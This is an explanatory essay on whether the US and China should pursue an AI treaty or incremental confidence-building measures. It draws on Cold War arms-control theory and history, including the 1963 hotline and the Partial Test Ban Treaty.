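# Small steps or a grand bargain: confidence-building and precedent in AI arms control

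## What is the choice between a grand bargain and small steps?

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to open a dialogue on artificial intelligence (AI) and set up a channel for serious AI incidents, according to the White House fact sheet in IANS's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). They set no limits on what either country may build. As the summit closed, President Donald Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" (*Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts*, 2026).

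Rival governments have two broad ways to make competition over a dangerous technology safer. They can negotiate one comprehensive deal, a grand bargain, that settles the main questions together. Or they can accumulate small measures, such as pledges, shared definitions, warning channels and unofficial talks, in the hope that these reduce the danger on their own or lead to something larger. The September agreement is plainly a small measure. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who put the idea to Chinese officials, presented it as a line of communication and nothing like a treaty, as Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reported. Even its basic workings were vague at the start: Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that nobody had explained which incidents would justify using the channel.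 ("Super intelligence", or SI, is the Trump administration's name for AI in these agreements. Chinese texts say AI.)

Supporters of small steps think this is the right place to begin, while supporters of a treaty think it falls far short of what the danger requires. A third group distrusts both approaches. Semafor found sceptics in Washington who think even talking to China about AI could backfire, and the debate does not divide neatly along party lines.

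### The basic terms

Arms control is any agreed or tacit limit on developing, holding or using a weapon or military capability. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) cites New START, the treaty that capped American and Russian nuclear warheads until it expired in February 2026. Verification is how one party checks that another is keeping its word. Under an earlier treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors measured neutrons to tell the banned Soviet SS-20 from the permitted SS-25, because the two looked identical from outside.

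A confidence-building measure (CBM) reduces the risk of misreading or accident through information, contact or rules of conduct, without limiting military capabilities. The usual example is the hotline that Washington and Moscow agreed to create in June 1963, less than a year after the Cuban Missile Crisis. It gave each leader a way to ask the other what was going on, but removed no missiles. The term is sometimes used more broadly. *AI and International Stability* (2021), a report by Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre for the Center for a New American Security, borrows a list from the scholar Marie-France Desjardins that includes limits on military readiness and operations, which border on arms control.

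A precedent is a past act or statement of restraint that later governments can cite, expect others to repeat, or build on. For example, in 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, would make the final decision to use nuclear weapons (CNAS, 2026), and later negotiators can start from that agreement.

Two kinds of stability matter. Crisis stability means that neither side gains by escalating first or fears that it must. A government that expects to lose all its nuclear forces in the first minutes of an attack has reason to fire on a false alarm, but it can wait out an ambiguous warning if it is confident that those forces would survive. Arms-race stability means that neither side feels driven to speed up its build-up because of the other. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 served this purpose by limiting missile defences, which gave each superpower less need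 for extra missiles to get through them.

### Two different grand bargains

People use the phrase "grand bargain" for two deals that have little in common.

A grand bargain would be a treaty that limits advanced AI itself. An opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, *Tech insiders are building bunkers*, urged Trump and Xi to reach a strong agreement before reckless competition causes humans to lose control of the technology. The idea also has backers in the industry. Forlini (2026), in *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting*, describes a letter of 12 September in which Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, asked the two countries to agree on a "speed limit" for AI development. The article also describes a similar appeal from Sam Altman of OpenAI.

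Neither government took it up. Trump wrote that the only guardrail the country needs is a strong and smart president. On the same day, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry dismissed the American discussion as "fear-mongering". The suspicions behind these refusals contradict each other, but both work against a treaty. Trump sees a slowdown as throwing away an American lead, while critics in China and Hong Kong whom Forlini cites see it as a way to preserve that lead.

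Paul Triolo of the advisory firm DGA told Forlini that the two countries had also yet to agree on the role of government, or on which models to test and how. Without that agreement, it is hard to write a limit. Xi said at the summit that AI must remain "always under human control", which The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) took as some openness to boundaries. But Trump said that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). Xi's statement fits either reading because it gives a principle but no rule. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, took a middle position before the meeting, saying that nobody should expect a treaty but that the two sides should start discussing how to moderate the pace.

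The other grand bargain is a trade across issues, best known in the form of "chips for safety", in which the United States eases export controls on advanced AI chips and China makes stronger safety commitments in return. The idea is attractive because Beijing wants the chips. Mark Beall, writing in Townhall (2026) after meeting Chinese party advisers, laboratory directors and strategists, reported that every conversation began with complaints about export controls and only then turned to managing risk. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai predicted that the new dialogue would run through the trade negotiators and cover export controls as well as the governance of models. If Beijing also links the two issues, an American request for safety commitments that leaves the export controls in place offers China nothing in return.

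In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, 2026), Singer rejects outright the idea of trading chips for Chinese action on AI safety. At the first official US-China talks on AI, in Geneva in 2024, the Americans brought technical experts on extreme risks, while the Chinese brought diplomats who wanted export controls lifted. The talks made no meaningful progress. Since then, Singer argues, China has begun to invest in safety for its own reasons. Shanghai AI Lab has built tests for extreme risks, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said their results resembled his company's. Singer concludes that Washington doesn't need to offer chips to get Beijing to work on safety.

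The exchange would also be lopsided, because a safety promise is hard to check and easy to drop. Customs officers can count chips, however, and a laboratory keeps any model it has trained on them even if the deal later collapses.

In the September talks, US trade representative Jamieson Greer kept chip controls off the table, according to Stanciuc, and China still agreed to the dialogue and the channel. This supports Singer's view about talks, but it isn't evidence that China would accept limits for as little in return. It is also unclear whether Washington could deliver its half of a trade. Stan (2026), in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*, reported that even chips already licensed for sale to China were not reaching China. Supporters of one grand bargain also often oppose the other. Amodei, for example, wants the speed limit but also wants the chip sales stopped.

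### Where the nuclear comparison strains

Most thinking about an AI treaty borrows from nuclear arms control. But governments built nuclear weapons, while private companies build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Fujimoto and Benz, drawing on Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison, warn that companies competing for the lead may undervalue national interests. A government that signs a limit on AI has to impose it on firms that didn't take part in the negotiations, and even a government that only wants to exchange facts about AI must often get them from those firms.

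Nuclear warheads take scarce material and large plants to make, and most nuclear treaties centre on limiting their number. A similar limit would achieve little for trained models, because a model is a file that anyone with a copy can duplicate for almost nothing. Developers of open-weight models also publish the trained parameters for anyone to download, run and alter, and no later agreement can recall those copies. But training a frontier model still takes very large numbers of specialised chips, which is why export controls on chips have any effect.

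AI is also dual-use. Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2024), in *New Tools Are Needed to Address the Risks Posed by AI-Military Integration*, observe that developers can adapt a single base model to very different civilian or military tasks, so other countries can infer little about a country's intentions from the fact that it has the model. Having a ballistic missile is clearer evidence of intent.

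The speed of AI development makes all of this worse. Nuclear weapons evolved over decades, but the AI technology under negotiation may be out of date before the talks end. Horowitz and Scharre describe a similar problem around 1900, when governments correctly foresaw danger from air-delivered weapons and poison gas but wrote rules that were often poorly suited to the forms those weapons later took.

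These differences matter most for verification. The inspectors with neutron detectors measured a physical quantity against an objective standard. Fujimoto and Benz find no equivalent for AI, and they judge that mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer what happens inside a model, has not matured enough to produce evidence that experts would generally accept. Unlike a telephone line, a treaty that limits capabilities depends on solving this problem. Fujimoto and Benz suggest that it may be too early for AI arms control and that CBMs are the tool available now.

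### Menus of small steps

Horowitz and Scharre drew up an early menu in January 2021, for military AI. Part of it consists of ways to talk:

- statements of norms and codes of conduct
- direct dialogues between armed forces
- Track II talks, which are unofficial meetings of experts and former officials.

Some confidence-building measures address unreliable military AI. States could explain how they test their systems, agree on common test standards and share civilian research on safety. For drones and other autonomous systems that meet in disputed areas, Horowitz and Scharre proposed an agreement modelled on the US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972. They also proposed markings to show how autonomous a machine is and zones that such machines would stay out of. For nuclear forces, they suggested that states promise to keep humans in control of every launch and ban nuclear-armed uncrewed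 bombers and submarines.

They offered these as ideas for study and noted their drawbacks. Helping a rival test its systems better may prevent an accident, but it also makes the rival's weapons more reliable. A ban on automated retaliation would make accidental nuclear war less likely, but a state that fears losing its leaders in a first strike might then feel more pressure to launch early. The incidents agreement avoids much of the verification problem because it regulates a drone's behaviour, which outsiders can observe even though they cannot read its code.

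Two years later the menu moved from armed forces to laboratories. Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2023), in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, report on a workshop that OpenAI and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab held with people from AI companies, government, universities and civil society. The participants' list included:

- crisis hotlines and the sharing of incident reports
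- model and system cards, which are public documents describing a model's abilities and known faults
- watermarks and other means of tracing AI-made content
- joint red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, and table-top exercises
- the sharing of datasets and evaluations.

Shoker and colleagues argue that confidence-building measures (CBMs) are easier to negotiate than a treaty, that governments can change or discard them as the technology moves, and that they can "start small" and grow into formal rules. Much of the programme depends on their claim that safety research is separate from performance research, so rivals can share the first and withhold the second. The separation is incomplete, because sharing safety research might also improve a rival's weapons. In their 2024 article, Shoker and colleagues acknowledge another weakness, which is that CBMs have no legal force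 and a government can revoke one simply to protest a competitor's actions. They add that states will join only if they see the same risks.

### The case in 2026

The argument for small steps now comes from both countries. In *Beyond the AI Race*, Xiao Qian of the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing proposes a move "From Grand Bargains to Incremental Steps". Xiao starts from the risk that an AI malfunction may look like a coordinated attack. Because AI systems act quickly, officials have little time to find out which it is. Talk of a "race" adds to the danger because it leads each side to treat the other's precautions as strategic moves. Trust is too low for a sweeping framework, so Xiao proposes narrower measures: technical exchanges on safety evaluation, joint or parallel exercises built around system failures, a dialogue on terminology,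 and work on a channel for incidents whose cause is uncertain.

Singer also wants to begin with testing, but only for the most extreme risks. In Singer's view, neither side should reveal how it tries to extract sensitive data from a model, or share the specialised biological knowledge that goes into one. Xiao says sweeping frameworks may be unrealistic, and Singer thinks a broad détente would also be undesirable. Bessent's account of the official dialogue in November came close to both proposals. According to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026), the dialogue covers practices for testing advanced models before release and communication about serious incidents, with no commitment to slow development.

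Xiao cites arms control agreements as well as hotlines among the successes of the Cold War, so the same history could also support the case for a treaty. For AI, the claim that contact between experts gradually rebuilds trust is still a prediction.

### Three tests

Each measure on these menus, like a treaty, can be judged by whether it reduces accidents and misreading, slows the race, and survives a crisis.

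A measure can pass one test and fail another. An incident channel might stop a malfunction from turning into a confrontation while both countries keep building as fast as before. A speed limit would address the race directly, but a party that suspected cheating might abandon it in a crisis. Past agreements have a mixed record of surviving crises. Confidence-building agreements between India and China failed to prevent their troops from clashing on the Himalayan border in 2020, but both sides generally kept to the rule against using firearms, and Horowitz and Scharre think this probably saved lives. In the First World War, the old rules on attacking ships broke down once submarine crews found that obeying them meant surfacing within range of enemy guns.

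## How could small steps build restraint between rivals?

Most of the theory behind small steps dates from the Cold War, when economists, psychologists and political scientists asked how two hostile governments could hold back without trust or a higher authority to enforce their promises. They found several mechanisms, which don't always work well together. For example, a concession small enough to be safe may not prove anything to the other side.

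### Misperception and the security dilemma

Two governments may each want only to keep what they have and still end up in an arms race. The political scientist Robert Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, attributed this to the security dilemma, in which much of what a state does to make itself safer makes others less safe. Before the First World War, Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but the same ships could raid any coast and cut off any colony. Sir Edward Grey, the foreign secretary, told the king that a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, whereas no British victory at sea would open the way to Berlin. Jervis calls Grey's argument half right because it left out Germany's colonies and trade, which the British fleet could seize in any quarrel.

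Misperception makes the dilemma worse. A government that knows its own weapons are defensive tends to assume that its rival knows this too, so it sees the rival's objections or arming as signs of aggression. In 1949 Secretary of State Dean Acheson told senators that any country alarmed by the new NATO treaty should remember the biblical saying that the guilty flee when nobody pursues them, which implied that Soviet alarm could only be evidence of guilt.

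Confidence-building measures are meant to break this habit by giving each side facts that support a more innocent explanation. A message can sometimes do the same. When Nikita Khrushchev offered to withdraw Soviet missiles from Cuba in 1962, he also assured President Kennedy that Soviet leaders knew they could not attack the United States successfully. If Kennedy believed this, he had less reason to strike first.

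Reassurance helps most when both sides prefer mutual restraint. Jervis compares that case to Rousseau's Stag Hunt, in which hunters who would all rather share a stag go after rabbits because they doubt one another. But many rivalries look more like a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each side does better by arming no matter what the other does, so accurate information is not enough to produce restraint. A state can also reassure the wrong government. In the 1930s, British leaders treated Hitler as a man with limited grievances whom they could satisfy, partly because of how they understood the causes of the First World War.

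Jervis adds that the security dilemma eases when defence has the advantage over attack and when defensive forces look different from offensive ones. General-purpose AI is dual-use, so its defensive and offensive uses are hard to tell apart.

### Repeated exchange

Rivals in a Prisoner's Dilemma can still cooperate if they expect to meet again. The best-known work on this is Robert Axelrod's *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984). Axelrod invited people to submit computer programs to play the game repeatedly against one another. The winner, Tit for Tat, cooperated in the first round, then copied its opponent's previous move. It could never outscore an opponent in a single match, but it had the highest total because it got so many other programs to cooperate.

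A small example shows what repetition can and can't do. Suppose that in each round two states decide at the same moment whether to make a concession. A concession costs the giver 0.4 and is worth 1 to the other side. One state's result for the round is then:

| | Rival concedes | Rival holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **State concedes** | 0.6 | −0.4 |
| **State holds back** | 1 | 0 |

In a single exchange, a state does better by 0.4 if it withholds cooperation, whatever its rival does. Both states therefore withhold cooperation and get nothing, although each could have had 0.6 if both had cooperated.

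Now suppose that after every round there is a chance *p* of another, and that any defection ends cooperation for good. A state that defects saves 0.4 today but gives up 0.6 in every later round. The expected number of later rounds is *p*/(1 − *p*), so cooperation holds when

0.6 × *p*/(1 − *p*) ≥ 0.4,

which means that *p* must be at least 0.4. Rivals who think there is a slightly better than even chance of dealing with each other again can keep such an arrangement going.

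The arrangement fails if both rivals know which round will be the last. In that round, neither has any future cooperation to protect, so both defect. Nothing they do in the round before can then affect the last one, so they defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. An agreement with no fixed end avoids this problem.

The size of each step also matters. Suppose each state must give up 4 in one round, while all later rounds stay as before. A defector now keeps that 4 and still loses only 0.6 per later round, so *p* must be at least 4/4.6, or about 0.87. The two states must expect nearly seven further rounds on average, where previously less than one was enough. How much each state gains from the other's restraint in that round does not affect this threshold, because a defector receives that gain anyway.

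Small steps work only while no single step is decisive. If a state could win the whole contest in one round, the prospect of a long series of modest exchanges would not be enough to make it hold back. Jervis describes a similar American argument over the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of a crash programme thought the United States could safely let the Soviet Union get ahead for a time, while supporters thought a Soviet lead made catastrophe "all but certain". People disagree just as much about whether AI could give one side a decisive lead.

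Slow detection has a similar effect. If a state can cheat for one extra round before its rival notices, it gets the full payoff of 1 twice, and the required chance rises from 0.4 to about 0.63. Even imperfect verification helps, because it shortens the time in which a state can gain from cheating.

Governments can sometimes divide a step that is too large into smaller ones. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) imagines two parties who each promise the Red Cross a million dollars if the other does the same. Each is tempted to let the other pay and then keep its own money. If they pay in small instalments, each can test the other while never risking more than one instalment. In the example above, replacing one concession of 4 with ten of 0.4 would bring the required chance back down to 0.4, as long as the exchanges continue afterwards.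 But some decisions can't be divided this way, such as publishing an open-weight model, no part of which the developer can take back if a rival fails to respond.

Schelling gives another reason to start with minor deals. A government that proposes a bargain risks looking too eager, and a history of successful bargains protects it from that impression. That protection is lost if minor issues become so tied to the main dispute that any willingness to discuss them looks like weakness. If Beijing or Washington treated an incident channel as part of the quarrel over chips, for example, offering to discuss the channel would look like weakness.

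### Osgood's GRIT

The example explains how cooperation can last, but not how it begins. If each state expects the other to hold back, holding back is the best choice for both, and they can continue to do so indefinitely.

In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), the psychologist Charles Osgood proposed graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction, or GRIT. In an arms race, one side takes a step without asking, the other responds, and the steps get larger. Osgood thought the same pattern could run in reverse. The Harvard Crimson's *Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit of 'Unilateral Initiatives'* (1961) reported a talk in which he found hope in how quickly each superpower copied the other's moves. His examples of a first move included withdrawing from some foreign bases and making the American early-warning system work in both directions, to show that the United States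 did not intend to strike first.

Osgood (1983), in *Psycho-Social Dynamics and the Prospects for Mankind*, later set out ten rules for the strategy. Together they describe a sequence:

1. The state keeps enough nuclear and conventional force to answer an attack, so that no concession puts its survival at risk.
2. It declares a policy of reducing tension and announces each concession before making it.
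3. It invites the rival to respond in some form but doesn't dictate what form, because an exact demand would sound like a threat.
4. It carries out the concession on schedule, whatever the rival has promised, and chooses acts that the rival can check.
5. It continues for a considerable time, in different places and fields. If the rival responds, the concessions grow. If not, they stay about the same size.

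GRIT is more patient than Tit for Tat, which stops cooperating after one refusal. Clinton St. Quarterly (1987) quotes Osgood's remark that GRIT is "more like courtship than marriage". A patient side loses something when its concessions go unanswered, but keeping each step small limits the loss. Using the figures above, five unanswered concessions would mean a loss of 2, half the loss from the single large one.

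A rival that knows the concessions will continue may accept them without reciprocating. Osgood relied on world opinion and the promise of larger concessions to draw out a response. He also thought that reciprocating voluntarily would soften a rival's attitude more than anything else. This last claim is about psychology, and the calculations of the repeated game don't support it.

He insisted that governments not mix conciliation with threats, which he said would destroy the credibility of both. Few governments could follow this rule. A government that offered talks on AI safety while tightening its controls on chips would be breaking it, and its rival could choose which signal to believe.

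Sarah Bidgood, a specialist on nuclear nonproliferation, argues that GRIT could help bring Washington and Moscow back to nuclear talks. She also notes the scholar Nicholas Wheeler's objection that nothing in GRIT ensures that a state which behaves well on small matters will do so when the stakes and the temptation are higher. In the repeated game, for example, a state that sees a 0.6 chance of a further round will make every concession of size 0.4, because doing so requires only a 0.4 chance, and then defect when the step of size 4 arrives. The state cooperated honestly on the small steps, but its record was a poor guide to how it would act on a larger one. Osgood believed that the American and Soviet exchanges of 1963 were the one real trial of his strategy.

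### Costly signals

Andrew Kydd, a political scientist who studies trust with game theory, treats a rival's concession as a signal of whether the rival can be trusted. A state that plans to cheat can promise restraint as easily as one that plans to keep its word, so a promise alone doesn't show which kind of state made it. An action is informative when it requires a sacrifice that a state planning to cheat would refuse to make. In Kydd's model, two trustworthy states can reassure each other if trustworthy states are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for cooperation.

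The earlier figures show how such a signal might work. Suppose that after each round the chance of another is 0.8. A state that means to cooperate can expect five rounds on average, worth 3 in total. A state that means to take one concession and give nothing back can expect 1. Either would give up 0.4 to make an opening gift that persuaded its rival to begin, so the rival can't tell from a gift of that size which kind of state it faces. It can tell if the giver has to give up 2, because only a state that means to cooperate would still gain.

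This creates a difficulty for GRIT. The Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives Reduce Tensions 50 Years Ago and Today* describes Osgood's concessions as small and reversible enough to leave American security intact. But if a concession is easy to reverse, a state that plans to cheat can easily make it too. Osgood partly addresses this by insisting that a state keep making concessions even when its rival doesn't respond. Three unanswered concessions that each lose a cheat 0.4 add up to a loss of 1.2, which is more than it hopes to gain. A long series of small concessions can therefore convince a rival when a single one would not, provided the rival waits to see the whole series before it gives anything valuable in return.

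By this standard, many of the small steps proposed for AI are weak signals. A government gives up little when it signs a statement of principles or appoints an official to answer a hotline. Such steps may still be useful in other ways. For example, governments can use a hotline to clear up a misunderstanding even if they distrust each other completely.

Yoder and Haynes (2020) tested Kydd's model in laboratory experiments and found strong support for it. The players risked far less than governments do, so the results are better evidence for the model's logic than for any forecast about states.

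Governments also have reasons to hide their interest in a deal. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, distinguishes between trying to show that two states' goals are compatible and trying to force better terms out of a rival. Jervis explains that the two can conflict because a state that shows how much it needs cooperation invites the other side to threaten a breakdown and demand more concessions. American and Chinese negotiators have to reassure each other and press for better terms at the same time if they discuss AI safety and trade in the same talks.

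### Focal points and clear lines

Rivals sometimes observe limits they have never negotiated. Schelling called this tacit bargaining and argued that the two sides arrive at the same limit by looking for a focal point, an outcome that stands out so clearly that each expects the other to choose it. Two people who have to divide 100 dollars without speaking will probably settle on 50 each. The even split may be fair, but it matters more here that both can see it is the obvious choice.

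Schelling used this idea to explain why armies did not use poison gas on the battlefield in the Second World War. Governments could have imagined many partial rules, such as gas only against soldiers or gas only in defence. Each would have raised questions about amounts, places and circumstances that "no gas" did not, and two enemies who could barely communicate would have struggled to settle on the same answers. The case is an imperfect test of the theory, because governments had already signed a ban on using gas in 1925 and also feared retaliation in kind.

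Schelling applied the same reasoning to nuclear weapons. By the late 1950s some American strategists were arguing that a small nuclear weapon was just another kind of artillery. Schelling accepted that the physical difference was shrinking, but thought this made the line between no nuclear use and any use more important. Weapons came in every size, so no particular yield or type of target was a natural place to stop. He proposed an exercise in which people would win a prize if they separately wrote down identical limits on nuclear use. He predicted that they would match on simple limits, such as no use at all, but rarely or never on elaborate ones.

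A clear line also helps a government stop making concessions. Schelling pointed out that a negotiator who comes down from 60 per cent to 50 can hold firm there, whereas one who comes down to 49 looks likely to keep conceding. Similarly, a state that has accepted one small nuclear explosion has no obvious reason to object to a slightly larger one, and its rival knows this.

Precedents are powerful for the same reason. In Schelling's view, they influence bargaining far more than their logic or legal force would justify, because they give both parties a place to settle when no other is obvious. A proposal can have this effect even if the rival never accepts it. If one side has publicly suggested a rule and nobody has suggested another, both may turn to it in an emergency because each knows the other has heard it. A unilateral pledge on AI could become a precedent in this way.

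Clear lines have drawbacks, however. The most visible line may favour one side, as a river does when it leaves most of the disputed land on one bank. It may also forbid harmless acts along with dangerous ones. Many proposed limits on AI also have no obvious threshold such as zero. A cap on the computing power used to train a model could fall anywhere on a continuous scale, so rivals would be unlikely to choose the same figure independently. They could still agree on one explicitly, and a round number in a written agreement might then become a focal point.

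Schelling based this argument on a few wars and on puzzles he had tried on small groups. He said it showed where to look for limits, but not how likely rivals were to find them.

### Behavioural arms control

If states keep best to clear, visible limits, it may be easier to set those limits on what states do than on what they own. *Behavioral Arms Control and East Asia* (Kühn and Williams, 2024) builds a programme on this idea, defining behavioural arms control as informal initiatives that reduce military risk by addressing the actions that lead to escalation rather than capabilities. New START counted warheads and launchers, whereas a behavioural rule might bar states from attacking each other's early-warning satellites at the start of a crisis but leave them free to build weapons that could do so.

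Kühn and Williams chose this approach partly because China seemed unwilling to accept verified limits on its nuclear forces, and partisan divisions in Congress had made it hard for any American president to conclude a treaty and keep it. They also doubted that the methods of older treaties would suit a dual-use technology such as AI. Their proposals therefore rely on joint or parallel declarations. Kühn and Williams suggest that the United States and China notify each other of missile launches, as China and Russia already do, and refuse to hand certain nuclear command decisions to AI without human oversight.

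These rules are meant to keep states from particular acts, so they go further than classical confidence-building measures, which mainly have states explain themselves. But they don't limit the build-up, so they are likely to do more for crisis stability than for arms-race stability. Behaviour also isn't always easier to observe than capability. Many countries can see a missile launch, but no outsider can easily tell whether an officer or a program made a decision inside a command centre.

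Kühn and Williams acknowledge that deciding which behaviour counts as responsible is a political problem. Most of the recent codes came from the United States and its allies, and some research suggests that powerful states prefer informal arrangements because these constrain them less. China has told other governments that "crisis prevention should take precedence over crisis management", which Kühn and Williams interpret as a complaint about American naval patrols near its coast. Washington wants rules that make encounters between ships safer, but Beijing would rather the American ships stayed away, so a code for safe encounters would settle the argument in Washington's favour.

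Schelling had noticed another reason to refuse such rules. A state may want a crisis to look uncontrollable, because fear of disaster discourages its rival from taking risks. If both sides know they can keep a clash within limits, one of them may be more willing to start it.

Kühn and Williams hope that China will take part because it wants to be recognized as a responsible great power, and that countries outside the two camps will use their support as leverage to shape the rules. They admit that China may have no interest in arms control with the United States, or that the two countries' interests may not overlap.

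### When a precedent binds the wrong way

A precedent of restraint works only while each side expects the other to follow it, and an unanswered violation changes that expectation. Schelling argued that a government deciding how to respond to a breach must consider what it will seem to have accepted if it does nothing. If one state's forces cross a border and meet no serious response, both sides learn that the border no longer marks the limit, and they may find no other limit they both recognize between it and the capital. The episode also weakens rules that nobody has broken, because it shows that they may not hold either.

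For this reason, Schelling thought the first use of nuclear weapons in a limited war would do lasting damage. A government that used them once where they were convenient could not count on the old restraint in the next war. His example was Quemoy, a small island off the Chinese coast held by Chinese Nationalist forces. If the United States used nuclear weapons to defend it, he thought, the precedent would matter much more than who ended up with the island.

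Small violations can also gradually wear away trust. Schelling observed that a state threatened with one massive response can advance in small steps, each too minor to justify carrying out the threat. An attacker might first probe a rival's warning system with an AI tool, then copy data from it, and only later interfere with it. If the victim protested at none of these acts, it would find it harder to argue that the last one had crossed a line.

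Schelling's remedy was to make the penalties gradual too. A donor that threatens to cut off all aid over any misuse of funds may not be believed, but it can credibly withhold a little for each small misuse. Gradual penalties suit real rivalries better than the rule in the worked example, under which any defection ended cooperation for good, because one accident that looked like an attack would then destroy the whole arrangement. Tit for Tat is milder, but if both states follow it, a single mistake can start a long exchange of retaliation. GRIT would let the mistake pass, but a hostile rival might learn that it can take concessions and give nothing back. To choose among these responses, a government first has to know whether the other side acted deliberately, which it may misperceive.

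## What did small steps achieve in the Cold War?

During the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962, messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev sometimes took many hours to arrive. At one point Kennedy's advisers had two contradictory letters from Moscow and had to guess what the Soviet leaders intended, as Miller recounts in *Nuclear Hotlines* (2020). Over the next thirty years the two governments tried several small measures to make such crises less dangerous. Five left enough of a record to judge: a direct communications link, an exchange of conciliatory gestures, a code of conduct for warships, rules for announcing military exercises, and parallel cuts in short-range nuclear weapons. Relations often improved after these steps, but other causes could explain much of the improvement.

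### The hotline

Officials had suggested a direct link as early as 1958, without result. Two months after the Cuban crisis, the United States put a new proposal to the disarmament conference in Geneva. In a working paper, it warned that a government can mistake an accident or an unauthorised act for a deliberate one, and then respond too quickly and too strongly. The Soviet Union accepted the proposal in April 1963. On 20 June the two countries created the link by signing a memorandum, their first bilateral arms control agreement.

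The first hotline, opened on 30 August 1963, was a pair of teletype circuits for typed messages, not the red telephone many people imagine. The main cable ran through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, and each side wrote in its own language. Writing was slower than talking, but it gave translators and advisers time to get the meaning right.

The hotline's first serious test came in June 1967, when Israel fought Egypt, Jordan and Syria. The superpowers backed opposite sides, but neither wanted to be drawn in. According to Miller, they didn't use the line in the weeks before the war, then exchanged twenty messages once it began. Some of these did what the designers had hoped. When Israeli forces attacked the American intelligence ship *Liberty* on 8 June, President Lyndon Johnson told the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that American aircraft flying towards the ship were only going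 to investigate.

Two days later, Kosygin used the line to make a threat. He complained that Israel was still fighting in Syria despite Johnson's assurances, and warned that the superpowers might clash, with catastrophic results, if Israel did not stop within hours. Johnson thought he had to look tough and ordered the Sixth Fleet closer to the Syrian coast. The crisis passed, partly because Israel had by then captured the Golan Heights and was ready to stop. Miller concludes that the hotline intensified the crisis at that moment.

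American leaders also used the hotline to apply pressure. Henry Kissinger wrote that he helped draft a hotline message during the India-Pakistan war of 1971 to "keep up the pressure" on Moscow. Jimmy Carter said he used the line after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan to send the toughest message of his presidency.

Nobody knows how many wars the hotline prevented, if any. Leaders who had lived through the Cuban crisis might have been cautious in 1967 without it, and they could also communicate through embassies and private contacts. The hotline did not prevent another superpower confrontation in October 1973, when the United States raised its forces' alert level to deter Soviet intervention in a new Arab-Israeli war.

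A Harvard group also warned in 1983 that the hotline might not survive anything more than a very limited nuclear exchange, and the strategist Desmond Ball reached a similar conclusion in 1991. The two governments still kept improving it, agreeing to add satellite links in 1971, fax in 1984 and email in 2007. In 1971 they also signed an agreement on nuclear accidents. The hotline had been meant for emergencies in general, and the agreement specified some of the occasions for using it, such as giving notice of missile launches that the other side might misunderstand.

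### Kennedy's speech and the test ban

In a speech at American University in Washington ten days before the hotline agreement, Kennedy asked Americans to re-examine their attitude towards the Soviet Union. He announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states also refrained, and that talks on a test ban would soon open in Moscow.

Soviet newspapers printed the speech in full, and Soviet stations stopped jamming most Western broadcasts. Moscow dropped its objection to sending United Nations observers to Yemen, and Washington dropped its objection to full status for Hungary's UN delegation. Khrushchev said the Soviet Union would stop producing strategic bombers. On 5 August the American, Soviet and British foreign ministers signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

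The sociologist Amitai Etzioni, in *The Kennedy Experiment* (1967), treated these months as a real-world test of the ideas behind GRIT, Osgood's strategy of unilateral and gradually larger concessions. He found that events broadly fitted those ideas. Kennedy moved first, the Soviet Union responded, and the exchange grew from gestures into agreements. By the autumn it was slowing. Etzioni thought this was because the Kennedy administration feared public hopes were running too high, West Germany and other allies objected, and an election year was approaching.

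Some exchanges continued under Johnson, though the Belfer Center points out that Etzioni's account missed them. Both sides announced cuts in military spending and in the production of material for nuclear weapons, and small withdrawals of troops from Central Europe. According to Russia Matters, the two sides did not negotiate these steps in detail.

The sequence is weaker evidence for GRIT than it appears. Russia Matters lists the hotline first among the results of Kennedy's speech, but the Soviet Union had already accepted the hotline proposal in April. At most, the speech affected the date of the signing.

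*Working with the Adversary* (McDonnell, 2023), a study for the research organisation CNA, describes an attempt at informal restraint that came before the test ban. In March 1958 the Soviet Union said that it would stop nuclear testing if the United States and Britain did the same. All three hurried to finish their tests over the next seven months, then stopped while they negotiated a treaty. The pause lasted almost three years and survived a change of American president. But the parties could not agree on how to detect cheating, and officials at home pressed to resume testing. The Soviet Union resumed in September 1961 and exploded the largest bomb in history the following month.

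Negotiators in 1963 succeeded partly because they left out the hardest problem, which was verifying a ban on underground tests. Instruments outside a country could detect an explosion in the atmosphere, but could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake. The United States wanted about seven inspections a year on Soviet soil, and the Soviet Union would allow no more than three. The treaty permitted underground tests, so it did not require inspections.

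The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty led to a large, measurable drop in radioactive fallout, but not in weapons development. Most of the roughly 2,000 nuclear tests in history took place after 1963, the great majority of them underground, and both superpowers used underground tests to continue developing new warheads.

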